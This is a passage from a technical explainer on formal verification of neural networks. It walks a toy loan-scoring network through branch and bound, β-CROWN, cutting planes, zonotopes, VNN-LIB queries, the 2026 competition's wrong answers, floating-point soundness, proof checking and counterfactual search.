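The number of cases depends on which neuron the verifier splits. If it splits the first neuron instead, the "off" case has a bound of −0.24, but the "on" case still has a bound of 0.09, because the slack came from the second neuron. The verifier then has to split the second neuron too, which makes three cases. Verifiers choose a neuron by estimating how much each split would improve the bound. A common rule, BaBSR, uses a quick estimate for every neuron. Another, filtered smart branching, takes the few best candidates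 from BaBSR and computes actual bounds for them. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that, on one image classifier, the second rule cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and nearly halved the running time.

Modern verifiers can process so many branches because bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications. A GPU can bound hundreds of cases at the same time.

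### Why attacks find witnesses and bounds prove unsat

A witness is a single input, so a verifier can find one without analyzing the whole box. It can use a gradient attack, which changes the input step by step to bring the output closer to meeting the condition. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step on one example.

At radius 0.3, where (0.6, 0.9) is the only witness, an attack that starts from the applicant's own data fails because both neurons are off at that point and the gradient of y is zero. From a point where only the first neuron is on, following the gradient increases both inputs and leads to the witness. Such points make up about a third of the box, so a few random starts will probably be enough. From a point where only the second neuron is on, however, the attack moves towards (0.6, 0.3) and gets stuck at y = −0.2.

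A bound usually cannot prove sat. For example, at radius 0.28, the triangle relaxation reaches 0.09 at (0.58, 0.88), where the network outputs −0.04. A bound can prove sat when every neuron has a fixed state, because the relaxation is then exact. Verifiers rarely fix every neuron's state on large networks, so they rely on attacks to prove sat. They still need bounds to prove unsat, because an attack can fail even when a satisfying input exists.

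### Split constraints and β-CROWN

When a verifier assumes that the second neuron is on, it also restricts the inputs to those with x1 ≥ x2. The calculation above did not use this restriction. CROWN and α-CROWN replace the neuron's two lines with its exact function but still take the maximum over the whole box.

Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound is incomplete if it relies on such bounds alone. Some combinations of splits contradict each other, and the method may leave such a case unresolved even after splitting every neuron. Xu and colleagues therefore called a linear programming solver whenever the search got stuck.

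β-CROWN includes the constraints in the bound itself by means of Lagrange multipliers. Suppose the aim is an upper bound on some quantity g in a case where z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, adding βz can only increase g in that case, so

max of g over x in X with z ≥ 0 ≤ max of (g + βz) over all x in X.

The right-hand side is again a maximum over the whole box, which bound propagation can handle. If the neuron is off, the method subtracts βz instead. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and β = 0 gives the ordinary CROWN bound. Wang and colleagues improve the multipliers and the slopes jointly by gradient steps.

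In the loan network, this tightens the limits on the first neuron in the case where the second is on. Here g = z1 and the constraint is z2 ≥ 0, so the expression to maximise is

z1 + βz2 = (1 + β)x1 + (1 − β)x2 − 1.

With β = 0 the maximum is 0.46, as before. With β = 0.5 it is 0.31, and with β = 1 it is 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16. Larger values of β raise the maximum again. In the same way, the lower limit rises from −0.66 to −0.36. With a smaller triangle for the first neuron, the bound on y in this case falls from −0.01 to −0.16.

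The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect contradictory splits. Suppose one split requires x1 ≥ 0.5 and another requires x1 ≤ 0.4. Adding β(x1 − 0.5) + β(0.4 − x1) changes an upper bound by −0.1β, so the bound falls without limit as β grows. The case therefore contains no inputs, and the verifier can discard it. This makes branch and bound on ReLU neurons complete with β-CROWN.

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with filtered smart branching to the original version of BaBSR, which solves a linear program for each case, on 100 queries about one image classifier. The average time per query fell from 2,368 seconds with BaBSR to 118 with β-CROWN, and the share of queries that exceeded the one-hour limit fell from 36% to 3%. β-CROWN explored about 200 times as many branches, so it was faster because it computed each bound more quickly.

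Splitting also compensates for weak bounds. For a classifier of handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, CROWN alone proved robustness for only 1% of the test images, while branch and bound with β-CROWN proved it for 70.5%. No verifier could have proved more than 76.5%, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack succeeded on them.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

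A verifier can also split the input box. Suppose it cuts the loan box in two at x2 = 0.6 and uses only intervals:

| Part of the box | Largest z1 | Largest z2 | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 from 0.32 to 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.18 + 0.26 − 0.5 = −0.06 |
| x2 from 0.6 to 0.88 | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.46 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.04 |

Splitting the input box once proves the query unsat without any triangle relaxations. The split works because it separates the applicants who could activate the second neuron from those who bring the first neuron to its maximum. Smaller boxes also tighten the bounds on every neuron, whatever the activation function.

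Input splitting scales poorly because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of an aircraft network gives 32 boxes. Halving each of the 784 pixels of a small digit image would give about 10²³⁶, and halving only a few of them would hardly change the bound. Neuron splits suit image networks better, because a single hidden neuron can depend on many pixels, and fixing its state removes its relaxation error. Neuron splitting also ends once no unstable neurons remain.

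Input splitting is therefore usually better for networks with few inputs, such as controllers, and neuron splitting for networks that process images. PyRAT, the verifier that Lemesle and colleagues describe, chooses between the two methods on this basis. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

In 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on α-CROWN and β-CROWN, added Clip-and-Verify, a method that improves both input and neuron splits. It removes parts of a case that cannot contain a violation and tightens the limits on the neurons in the rest. The developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it can reduce both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half for verifying that a controller is stable.

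### Cutting planes

The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it misses restrictions on combinations of neurons. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that expresses such a restriction. Solvers for mixed-integer programs rely heavily on cuts. A standard cut removes fractional values of the binary variables from the relaxation but keeps every solution in which they are whole numbers.

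*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts to bound propagation. A cut may involve the inputs, outputs and on/off variables of neurons in any layers, and each cut gets its own multiplier, much as a split does in β-CROWN. The cuts come from a mixed-integer solver that runs on the CPU, with its branching switched off, while the GPU explores branches. This works well for small networks, but on large ones the solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out.

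BICCOS, from Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, takes its cuts from the search itself. Whenever the verifier closes a case, it has learned that no violation has that combination of states. Let aᵢ be 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. The cut is then

(sum of aᵢ over neurons the case assumes on) − (sum of aᵢ over those it assumes off) ≤ (number assumed on) − 1.

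In the loan network, suppose the verifier has closed the case where both neurons are on, in which y = 2x1 − 1.5 is at most −0.34. The cut is a1 + a2 ≤ 1. The relaxed mixed-integer program also contains h1 ≤ 0.46a1 and h2 ≤ 0.26a2, so

y ≤ 0.46a1 + 0.26a2 − 0.5 ≤ 0.46 − 0.5 = −0.04.

With the cut, the relaxation settles all the remaining patterns together. Before, its bound was 0.09.

Cuts like this often add nothing within the search tree that produced them, because the other branches already differ from the closed case in at least one state. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to shorten each cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the case still closes. For example, "second off" alone has the same bound, −0.04, as "first on, second off". Dropping the first neuron gives the stronger cut a2 ≥ 1, which means any violation must have the second neuron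 on. BICCOS also starts with several shallow search trees, shares the cuts among them, and then continues with only one.

On one hard image classifier, β-CROWN proved robustness for 47.5% of the test images, GCP-CROWN with the solver's cuts for 49%, and BICCOS for 54.5%. At most 65% of the images were robust.

### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), records the cases it has ruled out as logical clauses. It gives each unstable neuron a true/false variable for its state. It chooses a state for one neuron, works out what follows from the existing clauses, and then computes bounds. If the bounds rule out a violation, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

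On the loan query, NeuralSAT could first assume that the second neuron is off. The bound of −0.04 then rules out a violation, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "the second neuron is on", which it now treats as a fact rather than an assumption. With that neuron on, the bound is −0.01, which also rules out a violation. NeuralSAT has no assumptions left to undo, so it returns unsat.

The benefit is greater when clauses involve several neurons. If the program has learned that neurons A and B cannot both be on in a violation, it can turn B off whenever it turns A on, anywhere in the search, without computing a bound. BICCOS expresses the same information as the inequality a + b ≤ 1. The clause has no effect until one of the two neurons is fixed on or off, but the inequality can tighten the relaxation before then.

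NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time. It discards its current choices but keeps the clauses, so it can try a better order of splits. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT solve 53% more problems on a difficult benchmark.

### Zonotopes in PyRAT and CORA

PyRAT and CORA track the relations between values by moving sets forward through the network. They use zonotopes, in which every value is a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise symbols e1, e2, …, each between −1 and 1. A zonotope is a star set whose coefficients have no constraints other than these ranges. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses CORA, explains that it uses zonotopes because they make linear layers and interval bounds efficient to compute.

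The loan box is x1 = 0.3 + 0.28e1 and x2 = 0.6 + 0.28e2. The weighted inputs follow directly:

z1 = −0.1 + 0.28e1 + 0.28e2 and z2 = −0.3 + 0.28e1 − 0.28e2.

Because the symbols are shared, x − x comes out as exactly 0. To find the range of a value, one adds the sizes of its weights to the centre and subtracts them from it. For an unstable ReLU, a common method encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the gap between them. In the loan network this gives, with rounded numbers,

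y = −0.375 + 0.18e1 + 0.05e2 + 0.136e3 + 0.100e4.

The largest value is again 0.09, so the zonotope doesn't decide the query either.

However, the symbols e1 and e2 still connect the output to the input. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes how CORA uses this connection to narrow down the inputs that could violate the property. In the example, e3 and e4 are at most 1, so y ≥ 0 requires 0.18e1 + 0.05e2 ≥ 0.14. Since e2 is at most 1, e1 must be at least 0.5, which means x1 ≥ 0.44. Similarly, x2 must be at least 0.376. Any accepted applicant must therefore lie in the smaller box [0.44, 0.58] × [0.376, 0.88].

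Repeating the calculation on this box gives a bound of about 0.004 and leaves only a tiny box near the corner (0.58, 0.88). There the second neuron is always off, so y is at most −0.04, which proves the query unsat without splitting. On larger networks, CORA combines this refinement with branch and bound, where the refinement considerably reduces the number of splits.

A single verifier can combine these techniques. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier Vibecheck uses bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

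### Timeouts

Branch and bound on ReLU neurons is complete only if it can run until no cases remain. Each further level of splits can double the number of cases, so doubling the running time may allow only one more level. De Palma and colleagues point out that practical implementations therefore set a time limit and return "unknown" when they reach it. This result means that the attacks found no witness but at least one case is still open.

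An interrupted run can still provide a useful bound. The result for the whole input set can be no worse than the result for its worst case, so the weakest bound among the cases examined holds for the whole set. Wang and colleagues use β-CROWN in this way as an incomplete verifier. SuperSimple, another entrant in the 2026 competition, does not split cases. It runs an attack, computes the CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and returns unknown if neither bound is good enough. On the loan query at radius 0.28, it would stop with a bound of 0.09.

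## How is an existing tool used, and how far can its answer be trusted?

To run a verifier, a user supplies a time limit and two files, one containing the trained network and the other containing the query. Most tools accept the same two file formats, so a user who doubts one tool's answer can give the same files to another.

### From a trained network to an answer

The network file uses ONNX, a format to which the common machine-learning frameworks can export. It stores the network's weights and its graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs. For the loan network, it holds the hidden layer's weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), its biases −1 and 0, the output weights 1 and 1, and the final −0.5. Roy and colleagues explain that the query language refers to this file instead of repeating the network so that the verifier checks the same model that is deployed.

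The exported file may not contain everything the bank's software does. If that software rescales income before passing it to the network, the user has to rescale the bounds in the query the same way.

The query file uses VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification*, proposed it because the lack of a common standard made it hard to share benchmarks and reproduce results. In version 2.0, the query about the applicant at (0.3, 0.6) with radius 0.28 looks like this, apart from an opening line with the version number:

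```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.02))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.58))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.32))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.88))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

The shape [1,2] means one row with two entries. Indices start at 0, so X[0,0] is x1 and X[0,1] is x2. The first four assertions describe the box, the last one describes acceptance, and a witness has to satisfy all five.

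The user then starts the tool from the command line. The *Command-line interface* page for the verifier NeVer2 gives a command of the form `python never2_launcher.py -t 60 loan.onnx loan.vnnlib ssbp`, where `-t` sets the time limit and `ssbp` selects one of the tool's two algorithms. The right limit depends on the problem. The 2026 competition allowed 20 seconds per query about sentence classification and 116 seconds per query about the aircraft networks. Ladner and colleagues measured startup times of 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, so a very short limit could expire before some tools begin working on the query.

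The query above should return unsat. With the bounds changed to those for radius 0.3, it should return sat and the input (0.6, 0.9).

### Properties that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express

Version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output. It had no formal grammar, and tool developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different versions of the language. Users could not specify whether a query concerned real numbers or the rounded numbers a computer uses. Ladner and colleagues add that it could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints.

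Users worked around these limits by building part of the property into the network. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the score y can ever exceed x2. This condition compares an output with an input. Since x2 is never negative, ReLU(x2) equals x2, so a third hidden neuron can carry x2 through to the output layer unchanged. The output layer then computes

d = h1 + h2 − x2 − 0.5,

and the query only has to ask whether d can be greater than 0.

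Two of the competition's benchmarks use this method. One concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the property to verify is that its output stays close to a given linear function of its inputs. The benchmark's developers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison. The other concerns networks that predict settings for a power grid. Some of the physical constraints contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not support, so the developers made each network compute by how much its predictions violate each constraint.

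For properties that involve several networks, users had to merge the ONNX files into one. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one deployed. A verifier also can't detect that two parts of the merged file are copies of the same network, so it can't reuse the bounds computed for one copy on the other.

### Several networks in one query

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and the competition adopted it in 2026. A query can now declare several networks, or the same network several times. For example, the bank may want to know whether an increase in x2 can cost an applicant the loan:

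```
(declare-network before
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(declare-network after
  (equal-to before)
  (declare-input  U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

(assert (== U[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (>= U[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<  V[0,0] 0.0))
```

The full file would also limit all four inputs to between 0 and 1. The query is sat. An applicant at (0.6, 0) gets y = 0.1 and is approved for the loan, while one at (0.6, 0.4) gets y = −0.3 and is rejected. If x2 stood for savings, the bank would be rejecting the applicant with more savings, which it would probably want to fix.

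The line `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same model file. The line `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. In both cases the verifier can transfer what it deduces about one network to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make it much faster.

Version 2.0 also allows several inputs and outputs per network, and conditions on hidden layers. It has a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning, which its developers formalised in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track were available in version 2.0, although some tools used the 1.0 files when they encountered constructs they didn't support.

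ONNX's operations are still defined only informally. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of them formally, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. Each verifier's developers therefore have to decide for themselves what every operation does, and they can get it wrong.

### Checking a witness

A user can check a sat answer by running the network on the witness, but has to rely on the tool for an unsat answer. The competition's organisers recompute the output for each witness themselves, using ONNX Runtime to run the networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 some tools left out the output or gave one that differed from ONNX Runtime's.

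Rounding is a problem even for this check. Earlier competitions accepted witnesses that violated the conditions within a small tolerance, which can change the answer to a query. At radius 0.29999, for example, no applicant in the box can get the loan, because the best corner, (0.59999, 0.89999), has y = −0.00002. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, (0.6, 0.9) would count as a witness. One tool could then prove the query unsat while another returned an accepted witness, and both would be right under the rules.

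The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the inputs. A witness is correct if its input lies in the allowed set and the output computed by ONNX Runtime meets the conditions exactly. If the output meets them only to within 10⁻⁴, the organisers put the witness in a separate class, where it still earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against a tool that answered unsat. In the query at radius 0.3, the input (0.59995, 0.9) would fall into this class, because it lies in the box and gives y = −0.00005. The input (0.60005, 0.9) would be invalid, because it lies outside the box, even though it gives y = 0.00005.

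The separate class exists because a verifier may round differently from ONNX Runtime and shouldn't lose points for a witness that is valid by its own calculation. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They fixed the software versions and used a CPU, which makes the verdicts reproducible, but a witness very close to the boundary could still get a different verdict on another system.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

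Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track, which had 3,373 queries. The organisers count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together, so a penalty can mean either a false proof or a sat answer without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Penalties | Correct answers | Benchmarks with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 661 on sentence classification, the rest on 16 others |
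| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on distorted digit images, 3 on aircraft networks |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

The penalty for a wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 queries about sentence classification correctly but finished that benchmark with −3,270 points, because the organisers counted 86 of its other answers as wrong.

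A bug probably lowered Agate's total. Its author, David Shriver, describes the tool as an early implementation and reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made its witnesses invalid. The results fit this account. Agate got no credit for a sat answer on any benchmark, and it received 46 penalties on the aircraft networks, where other tools found 47 satisfiable queries. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

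However, the bug probably doesn't account for all 955 penalties. Agate received 15 penalties on the power-grid benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 queries unsat. If α,β-CROWN is right, at least eight of those penalties were for queries that have no valid witness.

PyRAT, Vibecheck, NNV, Bright and n2v received no penalties. Vibecheck came second overall, and its developers built it over two months by directing Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A clean record is only limited evidence that a tool's answers are correct, because the organisers can detect a false unsat answer only if another tool finds a witness or they know the right answer in advance. In the benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT answered unsat to all 200 queries. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, answered unsat to 123, and no tool found a witness for any of the 200. ACT may be right about the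 other 77, but the competition results can't be used to confirm it.

### Proofs over real numbers and rounded arithmetic

Many verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic. This keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. A property proved for the real-valued function can therefore fail for the program that runs.

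The loan network shows how this can happen. At radius 0.29999998, the query is unsat over the real numbers because x1 + x2 cannot reach 1.5. The input (0.599999964, 0.899999976) lies in the box, and the 32-bit format can store both of its values. Their sum is about 1.49999994, so the exact output y is about −0.00000006 and the bank should reject the application. However, the format has no number between 1.49999988 and 1.5. The sum lies exactly halfway between them, and the standard rule rounds it to 1.5. The program then computes 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0 and accepts the application.

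The order of operations also affects the output. If the program subtracts 1 from x1 before adding x2, every intermediate result fits the format, and the output is −0.00000006 after all. Two programs that run the same ONNX file can therefore make different decisions about the same applicant.

The verifier's own arithmetic is a separate source of error. At radius 0.3, the largest possible y is exactly 0. If a verifier computes its upper bound in floating-point arithmetic and rounding lowers the result even slightly, the bound becomes negative and the verifier returns unsat for a satisfiable query. The proof is then wrong about the real numbers as well.

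Both examples depend on an output very close to the threshold. At radius 0.28, the largest possible y is −0.04, which is too far below 0 for rounding in a two-neuron network to change the answer. A user can allow for rounding by asking for y ≥ −0.001 instead of y ≥ 0. The necessary margin is harder to estimate for a deep network, where errors pass from layer to layer. An adversary may also search for inputs whose outputs are this close to the threshold. Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Jia and Rinard on exploiting numerical error in verified networks.

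VNN-LIB 2.0 requires the user to specify which arithmetic a query is about. The type `real` in the loan query means that the verifier may reason about real numbers and that the result may not hold for the running program. With `float32` instead, the query would be about the network in 32-bit arithmetic. Few tools guarantee their results for floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT's developers state that its results remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

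### SoundnessBench

Rounding matters mainly near the threshold, but a programming error can produce a false proof anywhere. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to find such errors, after an incident in the 2023 competition. Marabou had reported every query in the vision transformer benchmark as verified, and no participant could find a witness for any of them. These results later turned out to be unsound.

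A verifier that returns unsat for a region containing one of the benchmark's planted counterexamples must have a bug. The planted counterexamples have to be hard enough to find that the attacks most tools run first miss them. Otherwise the tool would return a counterexample before reaching the code that needs testing.

Such networks are difficult to train because the errors at the planted points conflict with correct answers everywhere around them. At each planted point, Zhou and colleagues stopped training the network toward the wrong class once that class led by a small margin, since a larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find. To keep the other answers correct, they repeatedly attacked the network during training and taught it the right answers for the inputs the attacks found. They found that training on only the latest attack often undid what the network had learned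 from earlier ones, so they kept the results of the last 300 rounds. They also included ordinary examples without planted points so that verifier developers cannot assume every query is satisfiable.

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on the benchmark, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims. The other tools did:

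- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its mean. On one of them, which had nine planted points, both tools declared all nine regions safe when they split on neurons. When they split on inputs, α,β-CROWN was wrong about six of the nine and NeuralSAT about three.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for all ten planted points in one network with the smooth activation function tanh, and for 19 of 20 in the two vision transformers.

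The first two tools had the same bug because they use the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds. The library computed bounds as if pooling patches never overlapped and had no gaps between them. This was not true of the benchmark networks, so the library computed bounds for a different network without warning. Its developers have fixed the error. Verifiers that share code can share bugs, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool interacts with Gurobi, the external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

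The 2026 competition included a newer version of the benchmark, with 60 queries about two networks. The tools in the original test had missed most of the hidden points, but the best tools in 2026 found many of them. α,β-CROWN returned 45 valid witnesses and Vibecheck returned 39. α,β-CROWN's only penalty also came from this benchmark.

Developers can also test a verifier without planted violations. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the computed values lie within the bounds the verifier derived. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug even if the query has no witness. Neither method can show that a verifier is free of bugs.

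### Machine-checkable proofs of unsat

A user can have the verifier produce a proof and check that proof instead of testing the verifier, and then only has to trust the proof checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a proof checker can be fairly simple, while a verifier is usually too complex for anyone to prove it correct.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a method for producing proofs in Marabou. Each proof is a tree whose branching points split a neuron into its on and off cases, and each leaf contains evidence that its case has no solution. This evidence relies on the Farkas lemma, which states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction.

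For the loan query at radius 0.28, the earlier split on the second neuron gives a proof with two leaves. If the second neuron is off, then h2 = 0 and h1 is at most 0.46, but acceptance requires h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5. Adding these gives 0.5 ≤ 0.46, which is false. If the second neuron is on, any accepted applicant must satisfy

h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5, h1 ≤ 0.411(x1 + x2 − 0.34), h2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 0.58 and x2 ≥ 0.32.

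Substituting the second and third conditions into the first gives 0.5 ≤ 1.411x1 − 0.589x2 − 0.14. The checker multiplies x1 ≤ 0.58 by 1.411 and x2 ≥ 0.32 by 0.589, combines them with this inequality, and gets 0.5 ≤ 0.49, which is false. The verifier finds the multipliers, so the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the tree covers every case. It doesn't need division, which helps to limit rounding errors. If rounding has led the verifier to a wrong unsat answer, the check fails at one of the leaves and the user gets a warning.

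The example assumed two limits, 0.46 for the first neuron and the sloping line above it. A complete proof must also derive these from the box. A large network has a great many such intermediate results, so proofs become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the verifier needs much more memory and must switch off optimisations that the proof format does not support. Some growth is probably unavoidable, since short proofs for every unsat answer would imply that NP equals co-NP.

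Researchers are trying to shrink the proofs. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. The ongoing work on abstraction aims to produce smaller proofs by reasoning about a simplified network and relating the result to the original.

The checker can also have bugs. Marabou's first checker was a C++ component of Marabou, so it could have the same kinds of rounding and programming errors as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and formally proves that the checking method is correct.

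A proof also doesn't show that the verifier read the ONNX file correctly. If the verifier misreads a pooling layer and passes the resulting network to the checker, the checker can accept a valid proof about a network that differs from the one in the file.

Few verifiers produce proofs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by the developers of NeuralSAT, presents a method for doing so, and Roy and colleagues have received proposals for a standard proof format in VNN-LIB. The competition organizers do not yet ask for proofs of unsat answers, but Ladner and colleagues describe making them mandatory as a longer-term goal.

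## How can a verifier find a counterfactual explanation?

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know the smallest change that would get her the loan. A reachability query only tests whether a suitable input exists, so the user has to restrict the input set to points within distance r of the factual input. The verifier then checks whether any input x' in that set receives the desired classification. If it returns sat, the witness is a counterfactual at most r away. If it returns unsat, no counterfactual is that close.

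For the loan applicant at (0.3, 0.6), this query is unsat at L∞ radius 0.28 and sat at 0.3, where (0.6, 0.9) is the only witness. So this point is the nearest counterfactual. Its output y is 0, the lowest score the bank accepts.

### Bisection on the distance

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, introduced a method called MACE that finds the nearest counterfactual by repeating such queries. MACE scales distances to run from 0 to 1 and keeps an interval that contains the distance of the nearest counterfactual. It tests the midpoint each time. Sat lowers the upper end of the interval to the midpoint, and unsat raises the lower end. For the loan applicant, the first five queries go as follows:

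| Radius | Answer | Distance of the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | sat | at most 0.5 |
| 0.25 | unsat | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | sat | between 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | sat | between 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | unsat | between 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

Ten queries narrow the interval to less than 0.001, and 17 narrow it to less than 0.00001. The witnesses can speed this up. If the verifier returns (0.7, 0.9) at radius 0.5, the upper end can drop straight to 0.4, the distance of that witness.

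The search ends with a counterfactual and a lower bound on how close any other could be to the input. The bound is only as reliable as the verifier's unsat answers. If the verifier returns unknown at some radius, the interval doesn't change, and the user can try a different radius or allow more time.

A mixed-integer solver can instead minimise the distance in a single program. Mohammadi and colleagues call this variant MIP-OBJ and compare it with a stepwise search, MIP-EXP. The distance to the counterfactual is not known in advance, so MIP-OBJ needs neuron bounds that hold for all possible inputs, and these bounds are loose. MIP-EXP starts with a tiny radius, doubles it until a counterfactual appears, and then bisects. It would test the loan applicant at radii of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. Both neurons are stable at the first three radii, so these queries need no splitting, and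 only one neuron is unstable at 0.08.

### Choosing a distance

The nearest counterfactual depends on how the user measures distance. For the loan applicant, the two main candidates are (0.6, 0.9), which changes both inputs, and (0.75, 0.6), which changes only x1:

| Distance | To (0.6, 0.9) | To (0.75, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, the largest change | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| L2, the straight-line distance | 0.42 | 0.45 |
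| L1, the sum of the changes | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| L0, the number of features changed | 2 | 1 |

L∞ is the easiest distance for a verifier to handle because its ball is a box. However, it counts only the largest change, so once one feature has changed by 0.3, all the others can change by up to 0.3 without increasing the distance. The resulting advice may involve changing every feature.

L1 also fits linear constraints. If x^F is the factual input, the solver gets an extra variable tᵢ for each feature and the conditions

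tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − xᵢ^F, tᵢ ≥ xᵢ^F − xᵢ and t1 + t2 + … ≤ r.

If a verifier accepts only boxes as input sets, the user can add neurons to the network to compute the distance. The size of a change d in a feature equals ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d), so two extra neurons per feature can compute it, and the query can limit the sum of their outputs.

L0 measures sparsity by counting the features that change. A mixed-integer program gives each feature a variable cᵢ that must be 0 or 1. If features run from 0 to 1, the constraint |xᵢ − xᵢ^F| ≤ cᵢ lets a feature change only if cᵢ = 1, and the solver limits the sum of the cᵢ. L2 involves squares, so it can't be written as linear constraints. Gurobi, the solver behind MIP-OBJ and MIP-EXP, can still handle it, but the methods based on SMT solvers failed with L2 on two of the three datasets that Mohammadi and colleagues used.

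MACE also accepts weighted combinations of the L0, L1 and L∞ distances. It divides each numerical change by the feature's range, so changes in income and age are comparable. The user still has to decide whether these distances reflect the effort a change would take.

### Restricting the changes

A counterfactual is actionable if the applicant could make the changes it requires. The user fixes an immutable feature at its current value by giving that input equal lower and upper bounds in the query file. For a feature that can only increase, such as age, the user sets the lower bound to the current value. With x2 fixed at 0.6, the nearest counterfactual for the loan applicant is (0.75, 0.6).

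Karimi and colleagues found that searches without such restrictions often give useless advice. They explained the decisions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model used the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Under L∞, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 84% of cases and made the person younger in 34%. When the researchers prohibited changes to age, the nearest counterfactuals in the affected cases were about a third further away on average. Under L1, fewer of the nearest counterfactuals changed age, but prohibiting the change doubled the distance in those cases. The researchers concluded that the model's predictions were strongly tied to age, which a bank might want to know for reasons of fairness.

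Categorical features need more care. Networks usually receive them in one-hot form, with one input per category, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. This turns Adult's 12 features into 51 inputs. A box that lets each of these inputs range from 0 to 1 would also contain a person who is half married and half divorced. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore make the inputs binary variables f1, f2, … and require

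f1 + f2 + … + fk = 1.

For an ordered feature such as education level, one encoding uses a binary variable for each level and requires f1 ≥ f2 ≥ … ≥ fk, so that nobody can reach a level without the ones below it.

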